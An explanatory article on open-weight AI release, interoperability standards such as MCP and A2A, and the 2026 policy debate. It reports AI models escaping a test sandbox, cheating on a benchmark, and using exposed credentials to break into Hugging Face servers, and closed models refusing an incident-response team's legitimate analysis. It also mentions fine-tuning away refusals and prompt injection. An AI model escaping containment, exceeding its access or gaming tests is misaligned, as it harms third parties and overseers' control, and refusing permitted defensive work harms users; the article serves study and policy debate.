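# Openness, interoperability and AI security: the safety case for open systems and the case against open release

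## What open, interoperable and secure mean for AI systems

Openness in AI is the degree to which a developer lets other people obtain, examine and change the parts of a model. Interoperability is the ability of AI systems, tools and services from different makers to work together or replace one another. Both affect security, but specialists disagree about whether they improve or weaken it. Some argue that AI is safer when anyone can download and inspect models and when customers can combine or swap systems from several makers. Others argue that releasing a capable model publicly gives attackers a tool that nobody can monitor or withdraw, and that every new connection between systems is another point of attack. The dispute is hard to follow partly because "open", "interoperable" and "secure" each cover several properties, and a system can have one without the rest.

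### Weights and what a person can do with them

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in tiny steps, over an enormous quantity of text or images, until the outputs become useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished weights is cheap. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

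A user of a closed model sends requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return answers, so the user never has access to the weights. With an open-weight model, the user can download them.

When a model's parameters are published, researchers can study how it reaches an answer. As the model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of intermediate values, which researchers in interpretability (the study of what those values represent) read and alter. Some of this work needs direct access to the parameters, which an ordinary programming interface does not provide, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai produced the framework together.

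Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model. Fine-tuning continues the training briefly on a small set of new examples, which adjusts the weights for a new task, such as drafting legal documents or writing in a language the developer neglected. It can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they run it on their own machines and keep the resulting weights.

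Open weights also make users independent of the developer. An organisation can run the model offline, so that patient records or classified documents stay on the premises, and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists both among the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Developers of closed models revise and retire them on their own schedule, which can leave researchers unable to repeat earlier experiments. Hardware limits this independence in practice, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a personal computer has. They also take some skill to operate.

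### The range of release

Many arrangements fall between total secrecy and total publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out six levels, which later writers have refined. The table below follows the version in Bengio and colleagues, with an example from Solaiman in the last row.

| Form of release | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
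| App-only access | Type requests into one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Send requests from the outsider's own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding it | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Study how the developer made the model, within permitted uses | BLOOM (BigScience) |
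| Full open source | All of this, for any purpose | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Developers can also choose who gets access at almost any of these levels. Vetted access to a hosted model is fairly easy to enforce, since the developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. A gated download, where the developer sends the weights only to approved applicants, is much weaker because the developer cannot see whether an applicant shares them. Solaiman judged gating a download unreliable as a technical mechanism, but still something of a barrier.

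Developers can also change how open a model is over time. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms between releases. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before releasing the weights for download, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public, because a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but no one can undo an open release. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, more than half of the foundation models (large general models on which others build products) on the market in 2025 already had open weights.

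People often call all of these models "open source", usually wrongly, since most come without their training code or data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. Version 1.0 requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. These freedoms are of little use without the system's components, so the definition also requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

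The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lets developers withhold training data they have no right to share. They must still describe all of the data and explain where to get any that is public or obtainable from third parties. The definition justifies this by arguing that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data.

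White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, took a different route and built a grading system. They separate completeness (how many of 17 components a developer publishes) from openness (whether each component carries a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it). Completeness comes in degrees, and the framework has three classes:

- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. That is enough to fine-tune the model or build a product on it.
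- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, so that an outsider can check the developer's benchmark claims.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and snapshots of the weights from the middle of training. With these an outsider can audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model.

The Open Source Initiative's definition appears to fall between Class II and Class I, since it requires the data-preparation code but not the data.

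Openness, by contrast, is a yes-or-no property for White and colleagues, and one restrictive licence on a required component disqualifies the release. BLOOM is unusually complete but fails because its licence forbids certain uses. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 would probably fail as well, because it required companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.

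These distinctions matter to the safety debate because the benefits and dangers of openness arise at different degrees of openness. A person can strip out a model's safeguards with only the weights, but tracing a flaw to its origin in the training data requires the data, or at least a good account of it.

### Three kinds of interoperability

Interoperability is separate from openness. A closed model can fully comply with a published standard, and an open-weight model can run on a machine that isn't connected to any other system.

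In its simplest form, interoperability means that a customer can replace one model with another. This works when both models accept requests in the same format, so that the customer's software needs little more than a new address. For downloadable models it also depends on the file format, and White and colleagues require one that common machine-learning software can load. Replacement is rarely perfect, since instructions that a company has tuned for one model may work less well with the next. But the ability to switch models largely determines how much a customer depends on one supplier.

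Shared protocols connect systems while they run. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools to complete a task, such as searching a company's files and then sending an email. Without a standard, programmers must write a connector for every pairing of agent and tool, so ten agents and a hundred tools need a thousand connectors. With an agent protocol, each agent and tool implements the standard once, for a total of 110 implementations. Under the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, a tool's server sends the agent a list of available functions, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it expects. The model reads the descriptions, picks a function and sends back a request in the set format. Other protocols let one agent hand work to another.

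Finally, organisations can make information about AI systems readable to each other. A laboratory can use another's test result only if it knows which test produced it, so the Model Openness Framework asks developers to give the name and version of each standard benchmark and to publish any custom one in full. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which can compare the reports more easily if they describe incidents in the same terms. Developers can also label AI-generated content by embedding a watermark (a faint statistical pattern) in an image or attaching a note of origin to the file, but a platform can use the label only if its software can read it.

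### Two meanings of securing AI

"AI security" can mean protecting a system from outsiders, who might steal the weights of a closed model or take over an agent by prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or email so that an agent reading it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In these cases the victim is the developer or the user.

Security can also mean preventing misuse, where a user asks the model for help attacking a network or making a weapon and the model complies. The user doesn't need to break into the model's systems to do this.

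Open release makes one of these aims easier to achieve and the other harder. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them, and an organisation that runs the model itself no longer has to trust the developer's servers with its data. But misuse becomes much harder to prevent. For a closed model, preventing misuse depends on keeping the weights secure. Bengio and colleagues note that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open weights, possibly without any of the precautions that a legitimate developer takes before a release.

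### Safeguards before and after release

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping to cause harm. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts safeguards into measures inside the model, measures in the software around it, and procedures such as audits and checks on users. Where a safeguard operates largely determines whether it still works after the model is published.

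| Safeguard | Where it operates | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful material out of the training data | In the weights | Remains, unless someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | In the weights | Remains at first; fine-tuning can undo it |
| Filters on requests and answers | In software around the model | Users can switch them off |
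| Watermarks and other labels on output | Mostly in software around the model | Users can remove them |
| Monitoring for signs of misuse | On the developer's servers | Stops |
| Identity checks, usage limits and account bans | At the point of access | Stop |
| Repairs after someone finds a flaw | On the developer's servers | Reach only the users who install them |
| Withdrawal of the model | On the developer's servers | Ends official downloads; existing copies remain |

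The entries marked "stops" don't fully apply when a cloud company hosts the model. Many people use large open-weight models this way, and the host can filter, monitor and ban its own customers. But no one can apply these measures to everybody, since a customer turned away by one host can go to another or download the model. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training.

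Two OpenAI models illustrate the last row. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users too much. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Most of the safety work on an open-weight model therefore has to come before release, including tests of what the model can do after someone has deliberately fine-tuned it for harm.

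### The events of July 2026

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government had revived efforts to restrict Chinese open models and might ban the most advanced ones. Later that week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), administration officials supported open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Fortune counted 25 signatories that day, and Google and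 OpenAI signed over the weekend. On Monday 27 July Moonshot put K3's full weights online, and Anthropic, which had not signed, published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having sought a ban. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The administration later changed course and focused on making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder.

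## The case that open weights make AI safer

Most supporters of open release accept that it has risks. They argue that keeping capable models closed is riskier, because it leaves a few companies to find and fix the faults in technology that everyone else depends on.

Columbia University and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, coordinated an early statement of this view, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, in October 2023, around the time of the UK's first AI safety summit. Its 1,821 signatories included the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The signatories acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but replied that the same is true of proprietary ones and called openness "an antidote, not a poison". In November 2024 the same two institutions brought together more than 45 specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia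 Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) presents the meeting's proceedings, which develop the general claim into a research agenda.

The July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft. Most of it is about competition and cost, with two paragraphs on safety. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Together, the three texts give four reasons to think open weights make AI safer: outsiders can check developers' claims, researchers can study models from the inside, defenders can run capable models themselves, and no small group of firms controls the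 technology.

### Checking a developer's claims

When a company says its closed model is safe, the public has to take much of that on trust, because outsiders can test the model only on the company's terms. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders who have the weights can audit the model for bugs and biases and compare its behaviour with the developer's account. Access to the weights also lets red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) use the same tools as a real attacker.

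Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned test versions for harmful uses and reported that even these stayed below its threshold for high capability, as Bengio and colleagues recount. Any laboratory with enough computing power can repeat that experiment, because the weights are public. Outside researchers can check a similar claim about a closed model only if its developer allows it.

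Some measurements also need numbers that a closed interface may not supply. Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model separates harmful messages from harmless ones. If the model returns only a verdict on each message, the tester can count missed harmful messages and false alarms at just one cut-off. If it returns a probability, the tester can move the cut-off and see how misses trade against false alarms. François and colleagues noted that GPT-4 and a Microsoft Azure service did not return the scores needed for this. A closed developer could choose to provide them, though, so this is a weaker argument for publishing weights than the gpt-oss example.

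Bengio and colleagues agree that open release lets more people look for flaws and makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find them. Most people download a model to use it, and nobody is obliged to inspect it. Some who do inspect it will be attackers. They can search an open-weight model for weaknesses that similar closed models share, where the provider's monitoring would make the search harder.

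It is also unclear how much of this checking requires publishing the weights. A developer can give auditors full access to a model before release, and an auditor with the weights can run any test that a member of the public could. But the developer then decides who gets access, for how long, and perhaps which findings they may publish, and it is unlikely to give its critics priority.

### Research inside the model

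Safety researchers have a more technical reason to want weights, which is to study the intermediate values a model produces. These values are hard to interpret because a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the values as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features match something a person can name. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight model Gemma 2. Outsiders can use them to see which features become active when the model answers a dangerous question, but they need the weights to run the model and record its internal values. François and colleagues expect this kind of work to benefit safety significantly in the long term.

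An older technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal values as well as reading them. Researchers find how the values differ between, say, honest and dishonest answers, then push the values toward the honest pattern while the model runs. François and colleagues report that this improved results by 18% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Bengio and colleagues report a more recent finding that removing harmful examples from the data before training can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than adding defences afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. To measure this, researchers have to retrain the model on harmful material as an attacker would, which few developers of closed models would let outsiders do on their servers.

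This last example is slightly awkward for the case, because the research addresses a problem that matters most when weights are public. A closed developer needs tamper resistance mainly in case someone steals the model. The interpretability results, by contrast, could apply to any model, but closed laboratories do such research too, on stronger models than outsiders can download. Open weights allow more people to do it, such as university groups and others who don't work for a company and could not afford to train a large model. The value of their work depends partly on whether findings from smaller open models also hold for frontier models.

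### Defenders and the Hugging Face intrusion

The 2026 letter puts more weight on computer security than the Mozilla statement did. Its signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and practice responding to them. Attackers can download the same models, and which side gains more is a separate question. Eight days before the letter appeared, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that gave the signatories an example of a defender who needed an open model.

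In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters it applies to public products. The test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but OpenAI (2026) reported that the models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then searched for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, might be storing them.

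OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online. Over the next few days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for its internal messaging system. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they had inferred from the benchmark's published documentation that the grader would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

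Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, which it uses to pick out real threats from the daily mass of security alerts. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and they first tried using leading closed models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis involved submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A later account by the company, quoted in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), identified the models as Claude Opus and Fable and said they refused "a large part" of the work.

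The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a version compressed by Nvidia on their own machines. In hours rather than the usual days, they used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The attack data, including the stolen credentials, never left the company's systems.

At this stage Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI was affected, according to a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Four days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating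 the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the episode as proof that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, was most troubled by the refusals, and suggested that restrictions meant to make people safer may do the opposite. Hugging Face was more restrained in its own disclosure, saying that the experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and vet a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it.

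Closed developers can partly address this problem by lifting restrictions for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for such defenders after the attack. This prevents refusals for organisations that apply in time and are accepted, but they still have to send their attack data to someone else's servers. Running a model in-house avoids that, but a small hospital or town council under attack may lack the hardware and staff to do so.

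Opponents of open release can also cite the incident. The intruders were highly capable models that OpenAI had deliberately made less likely to refuse requests, and anyone who has a model's weights can try to do the same. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The incident is therefore good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but much weaker evidence that open release makes them safer overall.

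### Concentration of power and failure

The letter's signatories also worry that if a handful of closed models become essential, each would be a single point of failure. An outage, a break-in or a badly judged update at one provider would affect all of its customers at once. An organisation with its own copy of a model could keep using it.

In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively forced two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Such an order could not have removed a downloaded model from its users' machines. Whether that counts in favour of open weights depends on whether the order was justified, since the ability to withdraw a model that really is dangerous is a safety feature.

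The political argument for open weights concerns who makes the rules for AI. The Mozilla signatories warned in 2023 that rushed regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. Brookings adds that a few dominant closed providers might gain enough influence over regulators to secure rules that keep rivals out. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights spread the ability to evaluate and govern AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. Because ideas of what is harmful vary between cultures and languages, the Columbia participants wanted the affected communities to have a say in defining harm, using tools that anyone can inspect and adapt.

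This seems right, but open weights spread the use of models more than the ability to make them. The few developers who can afford to train a leading model decide which open ones exist, and they can stop publishing at any time. Open models can also create single points of failure. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open base models, the products share the same flaws and may fail together, and there is no guarantee that every maker will install a fix.

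The Columbia proceedings also concede that closed models usually come with filters on requests and answers, while a company building on an open model often has to assemble its own from tools that overlap and do not always work together. Spreading responsibility for safety therefore helps only if the people given it have the means to carry it out.

### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories base much of their confidence on the precedent of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used across the US military. In their view, it "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and they expect the same to hold for AI.

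The precedent works because people can read source code. A programmer who spots an error can identify the faulty lines and propose replacements. Other programmers can compare the two versions to see what the change does. The project then publishes the fix for users to install.

Reviewers cannot find a model's tendency to give dangerous advice by reading its weights, as they might find a flaw in source code, because the tendency arises from billions of numbers acting together. The Chinese technology site Huxiu made this objection the day after the letter appeared, in a commentary titled *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (roughly, "The open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026). According to the commentary, the signatories start from the claim that transparent software is safer and end up defending a different one, that a model is safer because people can test it.

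Open models are also harder to repair than open-source software. To correct a model, a developer has to train it further, which may unintentionally change other behaviour, and then publish a new version while the old copies stay in circulation. Open-source software has a milder form of this problem. Many users are slow to install updates, but a person running an outdated program mostly endangers their own systems and so has a reason to update, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to keep the flawed version.

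Defenders of the analogy can reply that the developers of closed models cannot read their weights line by line either. Everyone has to rely on testing, and outsiders can test an open model far more thoroughly. They can run it as often as their hardware allows, examine its internal computations, and fine-tune it to reveal abilities that ordinary testing misses. They can also retrain it to remove a fault and publish the improved version. This advantage is real but smaller than the software comparison suggests, because a test reveals a fault only if the tester creates the conditions that trigger it, whereas a careful reader of source code can sometimes find a fault that has never been triggered.

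François and colleagues draw a narrower comparison, with security tools that both attackers and defenders use. They quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which described a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools does more good than harm, in part because attackers often get hold of them anyway. This comparison fits open weights better because it doesn't require anyone to read them. But it assumes that attackers could get something equally useful elsewhere, which may be true of only some models.

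### The signatories' interests

Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policy it recommends. Forlini argues everyone who spoke out against a ban on Chinese models had a business reason. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and will need new customers if OpenAI and Anthropic succeed in making their own chips. Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, would benefit from cheaper ones. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could bring welcome "price pressure". OpenAI sells closed models, but Forlini suggests it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

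The number of signatures also overstates the number of independent signatories. Huxiu noticed that the original 25 included the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator as well as the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that the two firms took the lead in founding in 2025. Huxiu also suggested that OpenAI and Google were absent because the letter threatened their sales of expensive closed models, but both companies signed within days.

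Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells closed models and has its own commercial interest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

Commercial motives explain less of the earlier support. Employees of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face signed the Mozilla statement in 2023, but so did Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and many other academics and campaigners who did not sell models.

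## The case that interoperability makes AI safer

Interoperability can give users some control over an AI model even when its weights are not public. A hospital that uses a closed model through a standard interface cannot inspect the model, but it can replace the model, put its own filter in front of it and keep its own record of what the model does. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024), written for the think tank New America, treated open standards for connecting models as one of five attributes of openness. It recommended that policymakers encourage developers to make models interoperable, and suggested that a body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, could host the work.

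They recommended this to promote competition, consumer choice and research. The safety case also depends on customers leaving unsafe providers, safeguards being transferable from one model to another, shared protocols making an agent's actions traceable, and common formats letting organisations pass on warnings. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

### Switching providers

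A customer who can easily change models has some power over the supplier. If a model leaks data or follows instructions that a stranger planted in an email, the customer can leave, so the supplier has a reason to fix the problem before that happens.

Switching also protects against outages. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if both rent computers from one cloud company, whose own failures take them down 0.1% of the time, both will be down together for almost nine hours a year. The benefit depends on how independent the providers are, and on whether the customer has tested the replacement before needing it. Companies that had tested a replacement were better prepared in June 2026, when the US government effectively forced two of Anthropic's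 models off the market.

Whether switching makes developers more careful is much less clear, and nobody appears to have measured it. The effect on price is easier to see, and Replit's president welcomed that price pressure when he defended access to Chinese models. Switching can reward safety as well only if customers can observe how safe a model is and have a reason to care. Customers notice outages and leaks of their own data, but they rarely find out whether a model would help a stranger write malicious software, and the victim would usually be someone else. Competition may therefore protect customers better while doing little to prevent misuse.

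Competition can also work against safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update to the same model that April. Switching between models carries a risk too. Hugging Face switched to an open model during its investigation because the closed models' safeguards had blocked its work. It had a good reason, but an attacker can switch to the model with the weakest safeguards in the same way that a customer can switch to the most reliable one.

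### Safeguards that work with any model

An organisation can keep its safeguards when it changes models if the safeguards are separate software. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for classifying content that OpenAI released in October 2025. Most safety classifiers learn a fixed definition of harm from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator supplies a written policy along with each message, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. A games company can change its rules by editing the policy, without retraining the classifier, and can apply them to text from any model. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit founded in 2025 to provide free safety software that each platform would otherwise have to build or buy.

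OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that running gpt-oss-safeguard on every message takes time and computing power. Attackers can also download a widely shared classifier and try different wordings in private until one gets through. That wording will probably work on other platforms that use the classifier with similar policies. Sharing a classifier also doesn't stop an operator from choosing not to use it.

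Testers can share software too. AISI has offered its testing framework, Inspect, as free software since May 2024. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a "solver" that puts each task to the model (perhaps with tools or several attempts) and a "scorer" that marks the result. Testers can run the same test on a different model by changing little more than the model's name. Inspect also keeps a detailed log, so another laboratory can examine the transcripts behind a score.

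This argument for interoperability is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on the cooperation of people who want to misuse a model. But two laboratories using the same software can still get results that they cannot compare, for example if one allows the model ten attempts and a web browser and the other allows one attempt and no tools.

### A request under the Model Context Protocol

Whether anyone can trace and stop an agent's action depends on which system sends each message and who records it. Suppose a company's accounting system supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an employee asks an AI assistant which of a supplier's invoices are overdue.

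1. The employee connects the assistant to the accounting system and agrees to let it read invoices. A sign-in service then issues a token, a string of characters that grants this permission and no other.
2. The assistant application requests a list of tools from the accounting server. The server returns descriptions of its functions, including one that searches invoices.
3. The application sends the model the employee's question and the descriptions. The model returns a proposed call: search for this supplier's invoices, overdue ones only.
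4. The application can show the proposal to the employee, approve it under a company rule or block it.
5. If the proposal goes ahead, the application sends the call and the token to the server, which checks the token, runs the search and returns the invoices.
6. The application passes the invoices to the model, which writes an answer or proposes another call.

The employee can consent to a kind of access at step 1 and to a particular action at step 4. Because the model reaches the accounting system only through the application, the application is a natural place to stop the model. The application can log the question, the proposal and the approval, and the server can log the token, the call and the result. An investigator would want both logs, since the server's log does not show why the model made the request.

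MCP makes these controls possible but enforces few of them. Under its specification, applications should get the user's consent before calling a tool, but the protocol cannot check that they did. For sign-in, it relies on two existing standards, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OAuth issues tokens that grant limited access, and OpenID Connect confirms who is signing in.

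### A request under Agent2Agent

Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent hand work to another, often at a different company. Suppose a company's purchasing agent finds that a supplier billed for twelve items and delivered ten.

1. The purchasing agent fetches the "agent card" of the supplier's billing agent. This file lists the billing agent's skills, its address and the sign-in methods it accepts.
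2. The purchasing agent obtains a credential by one of those methods and sends it with a message asking for a corrected invoice.
3. The billing agent's server checks the credential, opens a task and returns a task number and a status.
4. The billing agent works on the request with its own model and tools, perhaps using MCP to reach the supplier's accounts. If it needs a copy of the delivery note, it changes the status to "input required" and waits.
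5. The billing agent returns the corrected invoice and marks the task complete. Until then, the purchasing agent can ask to cancel it.

The purchasing company can require a person's approval before its agent sends the first message or hands over the delivery note. The supplier can likewise require a person's approval before its agent reduces a bill. Both companies can log the exchange under the same task number, which makes their records easier to match later.

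A2A deliberately hides the inner workings of each agent from the other. The purchasing agent receives messages, status updates and results, but not the billing agent's reasoning or the list of tools it used. This protects trade secrets and lets agents of different designs work together. It also means an investigator at the purchasing company can trace a task only as far as the supplier, unless the supplier shares its logs. If a task passes through five companies, the record of it is split among all of them.

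### Identifying and stopping an agent

A log helps only if it shows who acted. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up its safety certificates, for example, or find out whom to contact to shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger scheme that combines identifiers with ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person, report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

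NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes how people commonly share their own passwords and other credentials with AI agents. The service then records the agent's actions under the person's name, and it may be unable to cut off the agent without locking out the person too. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the identity of the person or system operating it.

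Many agents also carry long-lived keys that work for anyone who finds them. NIST advises using short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and "proof of possession", which requires an agent to prove it holds a secret cryptographic key before a service accepts its token. Measures like these would probably have limited the July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models used exposed credentials.

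Narrow permissions are harder to set for an agent than for ordinary software, because nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. Booth and colleagues put this to industry as an open question. They also asked what should happen when an agent combines several records, since an employee might be allowed to read each one but not to see the conclusion the agent draws from them.

Asking a person to approve every step is a poor substitute. Attackers already send people so many sign-in requests that they eventually approve one, and NIST expects agents that ask too often to teach users to click "allow" without reading. The approval at step 4 of the MCP example could then appear in every log without having stopped anything. Alternatively, the user could approve a plan for the whole task in advance, so that the agent interrupts less often.

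Identifiers mostly help with agents whose operators want to be accountable. Someone running an agent on a private machine can leave out the identifier or sign in as a human customer, and NIST accepts that businesses may struggle to tell the difference. A service could refuse unidentified agents, which would give honest operators a reason to adopt identifiers. But to enforce the rule, it might also have to demand proof of identity from human visitors, which would reduce their privacy. Shared connections also create new routes for attack, including prompt injection.

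### Who governs the agent standards

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Google had already transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced in August that A2A was joining the Agentic AI Foundation too. Having both protocols in one foundation makes it harder for a single developer to change either for its own benefit, and perhaps easier to agree on common rules for identity and logging. Still, the foundation's main backers include several of the largest sellers of AI models.

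Governments have so far mostly encouraged this work and left industry to write the protocols. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity.

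In the same month, Booth and colleagues' concept paper proposed using commercial products in a laboratory demonstration of how a company can identify its agents, limit their access, link them to particular users, log their actions and track the data they use. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, replied to a separate request from CAISI for information on agent security. The group warned that people expect more detailed control from identity systems than those systems can yet provide.

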